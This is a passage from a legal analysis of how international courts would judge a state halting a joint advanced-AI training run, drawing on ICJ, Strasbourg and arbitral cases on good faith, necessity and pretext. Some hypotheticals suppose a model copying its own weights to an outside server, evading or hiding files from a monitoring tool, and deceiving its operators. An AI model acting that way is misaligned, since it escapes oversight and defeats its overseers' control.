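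A competent government would not say that. The majority limited its answer to conditions that a member states openly, because a member's private reasons "enter into a mental process" and "are obviously subject to no control". Its answer about package deals also assumed that the member acknowledged that the applicant was qualified. In the second version of the invented halt, A wants money but speaks only of danger, so neither answer would cover it unless the partners could prove the real reason by other means and persuade a tribunal to consider it.

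The opinion is also weaker as a precedent because it was advisory, and so not binding, and because the Court did not find that any state had broken the Charter. It also depends on a list of conditions, so it would not help the partners if their treaty allowed a halt for any reason.

#### The dissenters' wider discretion

In *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Basdevant, Winiarski, Sir Arnold McNair and Read* (1948), four of the six dissenting judges read Article 4 as a list of minimum qualifications. The UN could not admit a state that lacked them, but it did not have to admit every state that had them. The judges called admission "pre-eminently a political act" and noted that the Charter had given the decision to two political bodies. Members of those bodies could normally vote on political grounds, they argued, and anyone who claimed that the Charter restricted this freedom had to establish the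 restriction clearly.

The dissenters also objected to the distinction between stated and private reasons. They thought it would be strange to let a state vote for a reason it was forbidden to mention in the debate. They agreed that nobody can discover a hidden reason for a vote and that the UN has no legal machinery to correct an improper one, but they still thought a member was legally bound to act in good faith and in line with the UN's purposes, even when it voted on political grounds.

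Keith cited both the majority and this dissent in 2008 to support his view that good faith limits broadly worded treaty powers. The majority and the dissenters agree on that, but they would apply it differently to a halt used for leverage. The majority would ask whether profit shares had anything to do with danger. The dissenters would first ask whether the treaty clearly confined A to considering danger, and A would argue that a decision about advanced AI is as political as one about UN membership.

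The majority's approach fits A's clause better. The dissenters relied on the role of the Security Council and the General Assembly, which exist to weigh political questions, and on drafting records that showed an intention to leave both bodies free. A member that orders a halt uses a power for a single stated purpose, without debate or a vote.

The majority was also less united than the vote suggests. Two of its nine members, Alejandro Álvarez and Philadelpho Azevedo, wrote separately about political considerations, and the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky argued that the opinion was therefore a minority view. His count seems wrong. Álvarez thought the UN could refuse a qualified state whose admission would disturb the international situation, but Azevedo apparently allowed political considerations only in deciding whether an applicant met the listed conditions, which is close to the majority's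 test. Counting only Álvarez against the majority still leaves it ahead by eight judges to seven.

*Individual Opinion by M. Azevedo* (1948) also answers an objection that A would probably raise, that its decision was too political for judges. Azevedo wrote that governments often make this objection in national courts, which have still managed to protect individual rights where law and politics overlap.

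States kept bargaining after the opinion, and the deadlock lasted until December 1955, when the UN admitted sixteen states at once as part of a deal between the two blocs.

### Lauterpacht on persistent refusal

In 1955, the Court again considered South Africa's mandate over South West Africa. In *South West Africa – Voting Procedure*, it unanimously approved a rule that let the General Assembly decide questions about the territory by a two-thirds majority. Hersch Lauterpacht, by then a judge of the Court, wrote a separate opinion that also considered how South Africa had to respond to the Assembly's non-binding recommendations.

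He thought that South Africa could lawfully reject any one of the Assembly's recommendations, but had to consider it in good faith and explain any refusal. A state that kept putting its own judgment above the Assembly's might eventually cross "the imperceptible line between impropriety and illegality, between discretion and arbitrariness", and so abuse its right to disregard the recommendations. The risk grew as the Assembly came closer to unanimity.

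Lauterpacht's approach would make a single halt of the project hard to condemn. Suppose the other nine members examine A's evidence, find no danger and recommend a restart on day 90. A could refuse if it considered their findings seriously and explained why it disagreed. If A then stopped three more runs over the same concern, ignored the nine each time and gave no new reasons, they would have a much better case against it. The approach would also oblige A to explain itself, although the invented treaty does not.

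However, the rest of the Court did not adopt his view, and by calling the line imperceptible he admitted that he could not say where it was. South Africa was also administering a territory under the General Assembly's supervision, whereas A's partners are its equals and nothing in the invented treaty lets them supervise its use of the halt power. The comparison would be closer if the treaty created a safety board that could recommend a restart.

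### Greece's objection at the Bucharest summit

The republic of Macedonia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991. Greece objected to its name, which it shared with a region that includes much of northern Greece. The new state joined the UN in 1993 under a provisional name, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", to be used until the two countries agreed on another. In February 1994 Greece restricted trade with it. In the Interim Accord of September 1995, which settled much of the dispute, Greece promised not to object when Macedonia applied to join international organisations, but kept the right to do so if Macedonia "is to be referred to" in the organisation by anything other than the provisional name.

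NATO invites new members only by unanimous agreement. At its Bucharest summit in April 2008, its leaders invited Albania and Croatia but told Macedonia that it would have to settle the name dispute first. Macedonia sued Greece that November. In *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), the International Court of Justice held by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken its promise.

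#### One member's conduct and the group's decision

Greece argued that it had not vetoed anything, because NATO does not hold formal votes and all its members had taken the decision together. It added that the Court could not judge the decision without also judging NATO and its other members, who were not parties to the case. The Court does refuse to decide a dispute when the legal interests of someone not party to the case are the very subject matter of the dispute.

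The judges replied that Macedonia was complaining about what Greece did before the summit's decision, which they could assess without ruling on NATO's conduct. Because Greece had made a promise only about its own behavior and not about what NATO would decide, it made no difference whether NATO had turned Macedonia away "exclusively, principally, or marginally" because of Greece.

The evidence was unusually clear. Greece had told its allies in writing that settling the name dispute would be the "decisive criterion" for its consent. Its foreign minister had said in March, "[i]f there is no compromise, we will block their accession". After the summit, its prime minister told the Greek people that Macedonia was not joining "due to Greece's veto".

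A's partners would not need this reasoning for the original halt, because A orders it alone, but they might need it for the restart. Suppose the treaty lets a stopped run resume only if all ten members agree, and A refuses. A might say that the project as a whole had left the run idle. If A had promised something about its own conduct, the partners could answer, as Macedonia did, that they were suing A for its own refusal. The promise to cooperate in completing approved runs might be enough, but a promise not to oppose a restart once the engineers had fixed the fault would be better. MacAskill's draft contains neither promise, so if the United States blocked a major decision, the other founders could not point to a promise like Greece's.

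The focus on conduct is less helpful to partners who want compensation. Macedonia could win without proving that Greece's objection had kept it out of NATO, but it asked for no compensation. Partners who wanted A to pay for 45 days of idle chips would have to show that A's conduct had caused the loss. This would be easy if A alone stopped the run and harder if several members opposed the restart.

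#### The defences that failed

Greece said that the exception in the accord applied because Macedonia would call itself "Republic of Macedonia" inside NATO. The judges held that Macedonia's use of its own name did not trigger the exception. In support, they noted that Macedonia had joined at least fifteen organisations since 1995 and used its own name in them, and that Greece had not objected to its admission to any of them. Similarly, if A had allowed several earlier runs to continue after the same warning sign, its partners could cite this to show how the members understood "unacceptable danger".

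The Court also rejected Greece's general argument that a promise should be read narrowly if it limits a right the state would otherwise have. A would want to make that argument about its own promise to help complete the run.

Another article of the accord protected rights and duties under earlier treaties. Greece claimed that the North Atlantic Treaty obliged it to judge each candidate for membership and object to any that fell short. The Court found nothing in that treaty that required Greece to object. It thought Greece was trying to turn a right to express an opinion into a duty, which would have made Greece's promise to Macedonia worthless. A would face the same difficulty if it claimed that a different AI safety agreement had forced it to order a halt, unless it could identify a provision that required one.

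Finally, Greece accused Macedonia of breaking the accord first. It relied on three justifications: a claimed rule that one side may withhold performance when the other fails to perform, the right to suspend a treaty after a serious breach, and the right to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop its own wrong. The judges found only one breach by Macedonia, an army regiment's use of a prohibited symbol in 2004, which ended that year. Greece could not show that it had objected to the NATO application in 2008 because of the symbol, so all three justifications failed.

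This would prevent A from halting the project and later justifying the halt by finding that a partner had once skipped a security audit. The ruling is consistent with *Equatorial Guinea v. France*, in which the Court let France rely on grounds that its first letter had not mentioned, because France was explaining its use of a discretion, whereas Greece was trying to excuse a breach. A could probably add to its account of the danger later, as long as its halt clause covered the halt. If a tribunal decided that the clause did not cover it, A would have to show that it had been responding to its partners' breach at the time.

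In *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Roucounas* (2011), Emmanuel Roucounas, whom Greece had chosen to sit in the case, argued that Greece had agreed in the accord not to object in return for serious negotiations about the name, so it owed nothing if Macedonia would not negotiate in good faith. The majority left open whether international law recognises such a rule because it did not accept Roucounas's view of the facts. Macedonia had been willing to put a UN mediator's proposal to a referendum in March 2008, and Greece had rejected the proposal. Because the legal question remains open, A could still argue that it no longer had to help its partners finish the run if they had promised to share safety data and then refused.

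#### A declaration and a twelve-year wait

Macedonia asked the Court to order Greece not to object again. The Court found this unnecessary because a court normally has no reason to suppose that a state will repeat conduct the court has declared wrongful, "since its good faith must be presumed". It held that declaring that Greece had broken its promise was satisfaction enough. The Court rejected Macedonia's remaining requests, with only Budislav Vukas, the judge Macedonia had chosen, voting against.

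Greece had argued that even a declaration would be useless because it could not change NATO's decision. The Court disagreed because the accord was still in force and Macedonia still wanted to join NATO, so a ruling would affect how Greece had to behave in future. This helps A's partners, because a tribunal could still rule on a 45-day halt after it had ended if the project was continuing and A could order another. If the members had already wound up the project, A could argue that only compensation was left to decide.

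After the judgment, the mediator Matthew Nimetz urged both governments to consider trying again to settle the dispute, according to UN News' *Greece breached accord with former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia*. NATO continued to insist on a settlement before Macedonia could join. In June 2018 the two states signed the Prespa Agreement, under which Macedonia became North Macedonia and Greece agreed to support its entry. North Macedonia joined NATO on 27 March 2020, twelve years after the summit and more than eight after winning its case. It had to change its name to join, although the Court had held that Greece could not object to its entry because of the name.

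The main obstacle to using the case against A is that Greece had promised not to object, whereas A has made no promise not to halt, and the treaty expressly lets it do so. The judges did not have to ask whether Greece was sincere about the name, because Greece had stated its reason publicly and the accord did not allow an objection for that reason. Drafters could put A in Greece's position by writing the halt clause as a promise that no member will stop an approved run except on listed grounds. The partners would then only have to show that A's stated reason was not on the list, but if A falsely claimed danger, they would still face the problem of proving it.

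### Hungary's suspension of the Danube dams

The facts of the Danube dispute most closely resemble a halt to a joint AI project, because a state stopped its part of a shared project, saying it was too dangerous to finish. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of locks and dams for electricity, navigation and flood protection, and to share the costs and the power equally. The main hydroelectric plant would be at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia. A smaller dam at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out the flow so that Gabčíkovo could release water in bursts when demand for electricity was highest.

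By spring 1989 the Gabčíkovo dam was about 85% complete, but Hungarian scientists and the public had come to fear for the river's wetlands and Budapest's drinking water. On 13 May Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros while it completed further studies. In July it extended the suspension and also stopped work at Dunakiliti, where a dam on its territory was to feed the Gabčíkovo plant. In October it abandoned Nagymaros.

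Czechoslovakia then began building its own diversion upstream. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty, and Czechoslovakia began operating the diversion that October. Slovakia took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia split in 1993, and it agreed with Hungary to take the case to the International Court of Justice. *Gabčikovo-Nagymaros Project Case Judgment* (Köböl-Benda, 2023) reviews the questions they submitted, which included whether Hungary could stop the works and whether Czechoslovakia could go ahead with its diversion.

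In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice found by fourteen votes to one that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and then abandon the works. Hungary said that it had only stopped construction and had not suspended the treaty. The Court rejected this distinction because the treaty described the works as a single, indivisible system, which Hungary had made impossible to complete. Likewise, A could not avoid its promise to help finish a run merely by calling the halt a pause, and would need the halt clause to justify it.

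#### Why necessity failed

Hungary had no such clause, so it pleaded necessity, a general defence that can excuse a breach of international law in exceptional circumstances. The Court took the conditions for this defence from a draft by the UN's International Law Commission. The breach must be the state's only means of protecting an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the emergency. It is also not the sole judge of whether it meets these conditions.

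The judges readily accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but they were not persuaded that this interest was in imminent peril. A danger must be established when the state acts, and the "mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" is not enough. A distant danger can count as imminent, but only if it is already clear that it will happen. The damage Hungary expected from the reservoirs was mostly long-term and, above all, uncertain.

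Hungary's fear for Budapest's water was more pressing, since the dam might have worn away the riverbed and lowered the yield of the wells beside it. But digging for construction gravel had already deepened the bed, and Hungary could have put gravel back. It could also have protected water quality in other ways, and could have negotiated changes to the project without abandoning it. Finally, Hungary had helped create the situation. It knew about the environmental problems when it signed the treaty, and in February 1989, three months before the suspension, it had agreed to speed up the works.

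Most warnings about advanced AI would fail this test. Suppose A's experts put the chance of losing control of the finished model at 2%. The harm could be far worse than anything on the Danube, but the Court asked whether the danger was established and did not multiply its size by its probability. If the model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, that would be stronger evidence of an immediate danger, but A would still have to show that disconnecting the servers would not have been enough. If A had voted a month earlier to enlarge the run despite similar warnings, it might lose the defence because it had contributed to the danger.

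With an express halt power, A does not need to plead necessity. A's clause applies if A considers the danger unacceptable, so the partners cannot require it to prove a certain and imminent peril. An annulment committee recognised the same distinction in *CMS v. Argentina* (2007), when it criticised arbitrators for treating a treaty's own emergency clause as the general defence of necessity. The clause may also spare A from paying compensation. Hungary accepted that it would owe compensation even if its plea of necessity succeeded, while a member that lawfully uses a treaty right normally owes nothing unless the treaty requires payment.

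Necessity would matter a great deal under MacAskill's draft, where a founder that used a kill switch might have no other defence. It could also matter if a halt clause had a time limit. A member that was allowed to stop a run for ten days but kept it stopped for 45 would be in Hungary's position from day eleven. If the member established necessity, it would have to resume its obligations as soon as the danger had passed.

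#### The partner's response

When a state halts a joint project, its partners may be tempted to carry on without it. The Court held by nine votes to six that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to start building its own substitute for the joint project in November 1991, but held by ten votes to five that it should not have put the substitute into operation. Operating it diverted 80 to 90% of the Danube's water before returning it downstream. This was a disproportionate countermeasure against Hungary's breach because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

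A's partners could draw a similar line. They could prepare another data centre during the halt, but using jointly owned model weights to restart the run there and exclude A would be riskier. Their position would in some ways be weaker than Czechoslovakia's, because Hungary's stoppage was a breach and A's may turn out to be lawful. But model weights can be copied, so using them would not deprive A of its own copy in the way the diversion deprived Hungary of water. A would instead lose its share of control and its ability to prevent a danger it still believed was real.

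#### A reasonable application of the treaty

The Court held by eleven votes to four that Hungary had not ended the treaty in 1992. Both states had broken the treaty, but it remained in force. The Court was concerned that treaties would become less stable if two parties could end one by each failing to perform it. It said that good faith required Hungary and Slovakia to apply the treaty reasonably and "in such a manner that its purpose can be realized", and that this purpose should prevail over the treaty's literal application.

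The dissenters in *Ukraine v. Russia* relied on this passage. It would help A's partners argue that a member may not use the halt clause to prevent the project from ever finishing. But the judges who wrote it used it to guide future negotiations. They had already found both breaches on other grounds, so the case does not show that unreasonable conduct alone breaks a treaty. In addition, the AI project's purpose is to build safe AGI, and A would say that a cautious halt serves that purpose better than continuing without a pause.

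The Court's ruling also gives A some support. It said that states must take new environmental knowledge and standards into account even when continuing an activity begun years earlier, and it stressed vigilance because environmental damage is often irreversible. A could ask its partners to review an approved run in light of new safety research, and they could not refuse to discuss it merely because they approved the run before the research appeared. Hungary could have sought a similar review under its treaty, but it lost because it stopped the works itself.

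By thirteen votes to two, the judges told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith and take all necessary measures to achieve the treaty's aims. They did not require either state to build the Nagymaros dam, because both had given up the plan to generate power in bursts and the dam no longer had a purpose. Each state owed the other compensation for its breach, and the Court suggested that they cancel these claims against each other as part of a wider settlement.

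An order like this would suit a halt that had lasted months and left the members unable to agree on whether to resume. It would do little about a run that A had stopped for 45 days and then allowed to finish, because by the time of the judgment the members could negotiate only about the lost money and the rules for future halts. The Danube negotiations had produced no final agreement by 2017, when Slovakia withdrew its 1998 request for a further judgment from the Court. The Gabčíkovo plant runs on the diversion that Czechoslovakia built, and the dam at Nagymaros was never built.

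## Proving that a safety reason was a pretext

Greece told its allies in writing why it opposed Macedonia's entry into NATO, so the International Court of Justice did not have to infer its reason. But if a state halts a training run for financial reasons and claims it did so for safety, its partners must prove what its ministers really wanted, and most of the evidence will be in those ministers' files.

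International courts start by assuming that a state is honest. In the Polish Upper Silesia case of 1926, the Permanent Court held that an abuse of rights "cannot be presumed" and that whoever alleges one must prove it. The International Court of Justice repeated that rule in *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023) when it rejected the American argument that Iran was suing under a commercial treaty to avoid compensating victims of terrorism.

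A's partners might need the same compelling evidence of an improper purpose and of detriment to themselves. Detriment is easy to show, since the halt cost the project $900 million, but purpose is harder. The judges did not describe what would count as compelling evidence, and they found in one sentence that the United States had not produced it. Minutes of a meeting at which A's ministers agreed that the run was safe and discussed what to ask for in return for allowing it would presumably be enough, but the suspicious timing of a halt would not. A later tribunal could ask for less, because the judges limited their test to "this instance", but accusing a government of lying about safety is at least as serious as the accusation in that case.

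### Pretext claims at the International Court

Few such accusations have succeeded. The International Court of Justice recalled that litigants had pleaded abuse of rights several times before the Permanent Court and lost for lack of proof, and Iran argued that the defence had never succeeded between states. Lo Giacco finds that governments nevertheless allege pretexts and bad faith much more often now. Armenia, for example, said that Azerbaijan had attacked Nagorno-Karabakh under the pretext of an anti-terrorist operation, and Israel called South Africa's accusation of genocide malicious. In her view, the Court has not yet dealt with these arguments satisfactorily.

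Ukraine tried twice to prove a pretext in one case against Russia, which the International Court of Justice decided on 31 January 2024. Part of the case concerned a treaty against the financing of terrorism, which obliges states to give each other "the greatest measure of assistance" in investigations. Ukraine said that Russia had refused its requests in bad faith, using translation requirements and unexplained claims about sovereignty and security as excuses. Ukraine counted 91 requests, of which Russia had carried out 29, while Russia counted 814 and said it had carried out 777.

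The judges could not verify either count, so they considered only the twelve requests Ukraine had submitted to them. Nine fell outside the treaty. The other three described the suspected crimes in too little detail to oblige Russia to help, so the judges never examined whether Russia's grounds for refusing were genuine. A's partners could lose in the same way if they asked A for "all relevant information" about a danger and then complained of bad faith when it refused. They would do better to ask for a particular test result and keep a copy of the request.

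The rest of the case concerned racial discrimination in Crimea. Ukraine argued that Russia had used a supposed threat of religious extremism as a pretext for searching and detaining Crimean Tatars. Russia had also banned the Mejlis, the Tatars' representative body. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group (2024), the judges held that Ukraine had not proved that Russia acted on racial rather than political grounds. The Court's president, Joan Donoghue, would have found that the ban on the Mejlis broke the treaty. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Ukraine v Russian Federation* notes that Ukraine had few statistics to offer because it had no access to Crimea. The commentary also criticises the majority for separating ethnic origin from political opinion, as if the Tatars' opposition to Russia were unrelated to their ethnicity.

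Ukraine therefore had to do more than show that the stated reason was false, because the treaty forbade only certain motives and political ones were not among them. A's clause is better for a claimant because it allows a halt only on the ground of danger. The partners would not have to establish whether A wanted to make a profit, give its own companies time to catch up, or please voters before an election, because the clause permits none of these purposes. They would still have to rule out a different danger that A preferred to keep secret.

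### Mixed motives and circumstantial evidence in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has more experience judging hidden motives, through claims under Article 18 of its convention. For years it made these claims almost impossible to win. According to Verfassungsblog (2017), applicants needed direct proof, such as a written agreement or oral evidence, that the state had an illegitimate purpose and no legitimate one.

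The European Court of Human Rights' *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017) changed this. Georgia had detained Ivane Merabishvili, a former prime minister, before his trial. He said the authorities wanted to remove him from politics. He also said officials had secretly taken him from his cell one night to see the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about a former president's bank accounts and another prime minister's death.

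The judges saw no reason to require direct proof or apply a special standard, according to a summary by the legal database Lexploria. They were not persuaded that Georgia had detained Merabishvili to end his political career, and did not think the prosecution of other former officials was enough to prove it. But they believed his account of the night visit. It was detailed and consistent, openDemocracy reports, while the investigation into it was slow and lacked independence. The authorities had not obtained mobile phone records, and the prison's camera footage had apparently disappeared within 24 hours.

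Georgia also had a legitimate reason to detain Merabishvili, since it reasonably suspected him of crimes. The judges asked which purpose was predominant. LawEuro's *Overview of the Case-law of the ECHR 2017* explains that this test falls between letting the legitimate reason excuse the hidden one and treating any hidden purpose as a breach. The predominant purpose can change while a measure continues, so a court has to consider how the circumstances develop, according to Strasbourg Observers (2017). The American Society of International Law (ASIL) summary says that Merabishvili's detention was valid at first, but that its main purpose later became to extract information. The judges found a breach of Article 18 by nine votes to eight.

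That attention to time would help in judging a halt. A might stop the run on day 80 because it is afraid, learn on day 90 that the model has passed every test, and then notice that its partners would pay a good deal for a restart. A's motive would then have changed from safety to leverage. Under the Strasbourg test, the partners could concede the first ten days of the halt and challenge the remaining 35.

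The test works less well when both motives are strong from the start, as in the third version of the invented halt, where A has seen a real warning sign and also stands to gain from delay. A tribunal could ask whether A would have stopped the run without the commercial gain, and whether it would have stopped it without the warning. If the answer to both is yes, either motive was enough and neither clearly predominated, so the judges would have to rank two reasons that A's ministers may never have separated.

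Other tribunals could borrow Strasbourg's approach to evidence more easily than its predominant-purpose test. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), which arose when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on inferences because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence lay. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The predominant-purpose test developed from an article that expressly forbids hidden purposes, and the invented treaty has no such article. According to *When is a State's 'Hidden Agenda' Proven?*, even Strasbourg requires a complaint of hidden purpose to be a fundamental aspect of the case. Partners who added an allegation of pretext to a claim about something else might therefore get no ruling on it.

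### Japan's whaling programme

Australia won its whaling case against Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2014 without proving Japan's motive. The whaling convention lets a state permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", despite a moratorium on commercial whaling. Australia called Japan's Antarctic programme, JARPA II, a guise for commercial whaling. Japan replied that the state granting the permits was in the best position to judge whether they were for science.

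In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the International Court of Justice held that whether a whaling permit is for scientific research cannot depend simply on the state's own perception. The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and they expected Japan to explain why they were. Those aims included monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling how whale species compete for food. By twelve votes to four, the judges found that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, largely because the catch numbers did not fit the aims.

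| Species | Planned annual catch | Actual catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50, after the trial | None |

An earlier programme had used much the same methods with a target of about 400 minke whales. Japan said that it needed to double that number and add fin and humpback whales to study competition among the species. But it caught almost no fin whales and no humpbacks, and it never revised the plan. The target of 50 for each of the two added species was also too low from the start, because Japan's own scientists had calculated that they needed at least 131 of each a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity.

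The minke target depended heavily on how quickly Japan wanted results. To detect one change in the pregnancy rate, Japan needed 663 whales a year over six years but only 87 a year over twelve. It chose six years for minke whales and twelve for the other species, which made the species hard to compare. It gave the judges inconsistent explanations for the shorter period, and its own expert witness called that choice arbitrary. Japan also said that catching fewer whales than planned still produced useful science, which made it harder to see why it had needed 850. Japan killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme and could point to two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of the whales.

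A judge asked Japan how it had studied research methods that did not kill whales. Japan produced a one-page summary of a 1997 debate and an unpublished paper written two years after its whaling programme began. Neither contained a real analysis, and the judges counted this against Japan. Japan had to supply the explanation and could not, so Australia did not need access to Japanese ministries to show that the analysis was missing.

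The judges had some evidence of motive. In 2012 the head of Japan's fisheries agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat", which people prize as sashimi. The judges used the statement to reject Japan's argument that its choice of species distinguished research from commercial whaling. They did not treat it as decisive, because they reasoned that states often pursue several goals at once and that an official's other motives do not make a research programme unlawful. But such motives cannot justify killing more whales than the research requires, so "[t]he research objectives alone must be sufficient" to justify what the state does. The judges decided the case on that basis and saw no need to rule on whether the whaling was commercial.

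This test deals with mixed motives more neatly than the Strasbourg test, because a tribunal would set A's commercial gain aside and ask whether the danger A named was enough to justify the halt as A carried it out. Suppose A says that the model has learned to evade a monitoring tool, and that engineers need six days to test this. A halt of six days, or even ten, is easy to explain. If A does not explain the other 35 days, its partners can make their case without showing that anyone in A's government wanted money.

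### The Chagos marine reserve

A year later, five arbitrators considered Mauritius's challenge to a marine reserve around the Chagos Archipelago, in the Indian Ocean. Britain had declared the reserve on 1 April 2010 and banned all fishing there. It had separated the islands from Mauritius, then a British colony, in 1965, and had promised in return to preserve Mauritian fishing rights as far as practicable and to hand the islands back once it no longer needed them for defence. Mauritius argued that Britain had broken its obligations under the law of the sea convention, and that the reserve's environmental purpose was a pretext.

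In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration* (2015), the arbitrators agreed unanimously that Britain had to have due regard for Mauritius's rights and act in good faith regarding its promises. They found that it had done neither adequately. Britain had given Mauritius incomplete information, consulted the United States much more fully, and led Mauritius to expect further talks before a final decision. It then announced the marine reserve without holding those talks.

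The majority declined to find that Britain had an improper purpose, but James Kateka and Rüdiger Wolfrum saw evidence of ulterior motives and would have held that Britain had violated the standard of good faith. Mauritius won either way, which explains why a tribunal that can condemn a government for poor consultation may prefer to avoid the question of whether it was dishonest.

A's partners could use this approach if A had promised them a briefing before any halt longer than a week and then sent only a press release. Without such a promise, they would have to derive a similar duty from the obligation to cooperate in completing approved runs. A finding of poor consultation would also help them less than a finding of pretext, because A could hold the meetings it had skipped and keep the run stopped. Britain could likewise, in principle, have consulted Mauritius properly and then declared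 the same reserve.

### Evidence that would count in a halt

The same facts would matter under all three approaches, but for different reasons.

| Evidence | Predominant purpose (*Merabishvili*) | Reasonableness (*Whaling*) | Due regard (*Chagos*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | The halt follows a lost vote on profit shares, not a new test result | The halt lasts much longer than the necessary checks | A extends the halt before its partners can respond |
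| Demands made with the halt | A offers to restart the run in return for money | What A demands would not reduce the danger | A makes demands but will not discuss its partners' losses |
| Similar runs | A lets its own comparable run continue | A cannot explain the difference by the danger | A tells some partners much more than others |
| Willingness to resume | A raises new objections each time the model passes a test | A never says what result would end the halt | A ignores its partners' plan for a safe restart |
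| Internal evaluations | A's scientists rated the danger low before the order | A has no evaluation, or one that supports only a shorter halt | A has an evaluation but withholds it |

A demand for money would be the most damaging evidence of motive, because fixing a dangerous model does not require changing profit shares. A demand for better security or access to test data would be less damaging, since a government that feared the model would ask for the same things.

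Internal evaluations can be hard to interpret. If a file contains one alarming report and nine reassuring ones, the minister may have searched for an excuse or may have taken the alarming report seriously. The dates would help show which. If A commissioned the alarming report after its ministers had decided on the halt, the report could hardly have been the reason for that decision. A may refuse to produce the file on grounds of secrecy. The Georgian and Japanese cases suggest that judges can draw conclusions from missing records, but only where they would expect a state acting honestly to have those records.

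### Scientific disagreement about AI risk

Suppose that on day 80 the model hides a file from its monitoring tool in three of 1,000 tests. One engineer thinks this is a fault in the tests. Another thinks it is an early sign that the model will deceive its operators once it is more capable. Both are sincere, and no experiment they could run that week would settle the question. Even if they agreed that the chance of a disaster was one in a thousand, they might disagree about whether that was acceptable.

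A government that wanted a halt for other reasons could quote the second engineer accurately, so its pretext could consist entirely of true statements. Experts for the other nine members could testify that the danger was small, but this would prove only that A had taken the more cautious side of a real dispute.

The halt itself is weak evidence of pretext, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose 60% of honestly cautious governments would stop a run on seeing this sign, as would 80% of governments seeking leverage. A tribunal that initially thought the two kinds equally likely would raise its estimate of the probability that A wanted leverage from 50% to only 57%. Suppose also that, after halting, 5% of the cautious governments and 50% of those seeking leverage would demand money. If A made such a demand, the estimate would rise to 93%. But if the tribunal presumed good faith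 and started at 10%, the halt and the demand together would raise the estimate only to about 60%, which is hardly compelling. Judges do not calculate in this way, but they also have to weigh such evidence against a presumption of good faith.

Experts in the whaling case also disagreed about whether the ear plugs of dead whales gave reliable ages and whether their stomach contents were worth studying. The judges treated these as matters of scientific opinion and did not hold them against Japan. They could still fault the programme because both sides accepted the equation for calculating sample sizes, and Japan's targets did not match its own calculations. No comparable equation converts a model's test results into a probability of losing control of it. A tribunal would have to look for other inconsistencies, such as between the danger A described and the length of the halt, or between this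 halt and A's response to the same warning sign in an earlier run.

### Reasonableness as the test for halts

The whaling test suits halts best. A tribunal can apply it without resolving the dispute about AI risk or ranking a minister's motives, and it requires the state that holds the evidence to explain its decision. Motive would still be relevant. If A's explanation had gaps, a demand for money could help the judges interpret them, much as the sashimi statement did in Japan's case.

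However, the words "if it considers" are an obstacle to any test stricter than plausibility. The whaling convention had no such words, and by the end of the hearings Japan had accepted that its decision must be objectively reasonable. If a tribunal asked only whether A's halt was plausible, the partners could use the same inconsistencies only as evidence that A never believed its stated reason.

A reasonableness test can also condemn an honest government that acted in haste and clear a dishonest one that documented its reasons carefully, and better drafting would not remove this objection. Japan had years of experience and a written research plan, while a government that sees a warning sign on day 80 may have only an afternoon to decide. If ministers expect judges to examine their reasoning years later, some may wait for better evidence, and a halt that comes too late could cost far more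 than $900 million.

A tribunal could partly answer this objection by requiring more explanation the longer the halt lasts, as with prior talks, with test results and conditions for a restart due by the third or fourth week. This would protect an honest government reasonably well, but a dishonest one could still choose a real danger and design a halt to match. It would, however, have to name a test that could end the halt and let the run resume when the model passed, which would leave it much less time to bargain.

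## Which tribunal could hear the case, how fast, and what it could order

Australia could make Japan explain its whaling programme because both states had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance, by formal declaration. In October 2015, eighteen months after losing the case, Japan replaced its declaration with one that excludes disputes about the living resources of the sea. Japan could do this because an international court has authority over a state only if that state has consented. A's partners therefore have to find a text in which A agreed to let a tribunal decide its disputes, and that text must cover a dispute about halting the project.

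### General acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction

A declaration like Japan's applies only between two states that have each made one, and only to disputes that both declarations cover. In 2025, 74 of the 193 UN members had one, according to the United Nations. Iceland made one in February 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*. The states most likely to matter to an AI project differ widely.

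| State | General acceptance? | Limits that could affect a case about a halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, China, France, South Korea | No | Not applicable |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No disputes with present or former Commonwealth members; six months' notice |
| Canada | Yes | No disputes with Commonwealth members; six months' notice |
| Germany | Yes | No disputes connected with military use of its territory |
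| India | Yes | No disputes with present or former Commonwealth members, or about national security measures |
| Australia, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand | Yes | None aimed at disputes of this kind |

Seven of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan have declarations. The exceptions are South Korea and the United States, by far the largest member. The United States ended its declaration in 1986, after the Court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about the mined harbours. The seven founders with declarations form 21 pairs, and the Commonwealth exclusions remove five of these, so at most 16 of the 36 possible pairs of founders could sue each other on this basis.

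The notice periods are a further obstacle. If Britain halted a run for 45 days and Germany gave notice of its claim at once, Germany could not file until more than four months after the halt ended. Britain, Canada and Germany may also change their declarations with immediate effect. A government planning a halt could therefore exclude disputes about AI and stop the run on the same day, but the exclusion would not affect cases already filed.

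### A jurisdiction clause in the project's treaty

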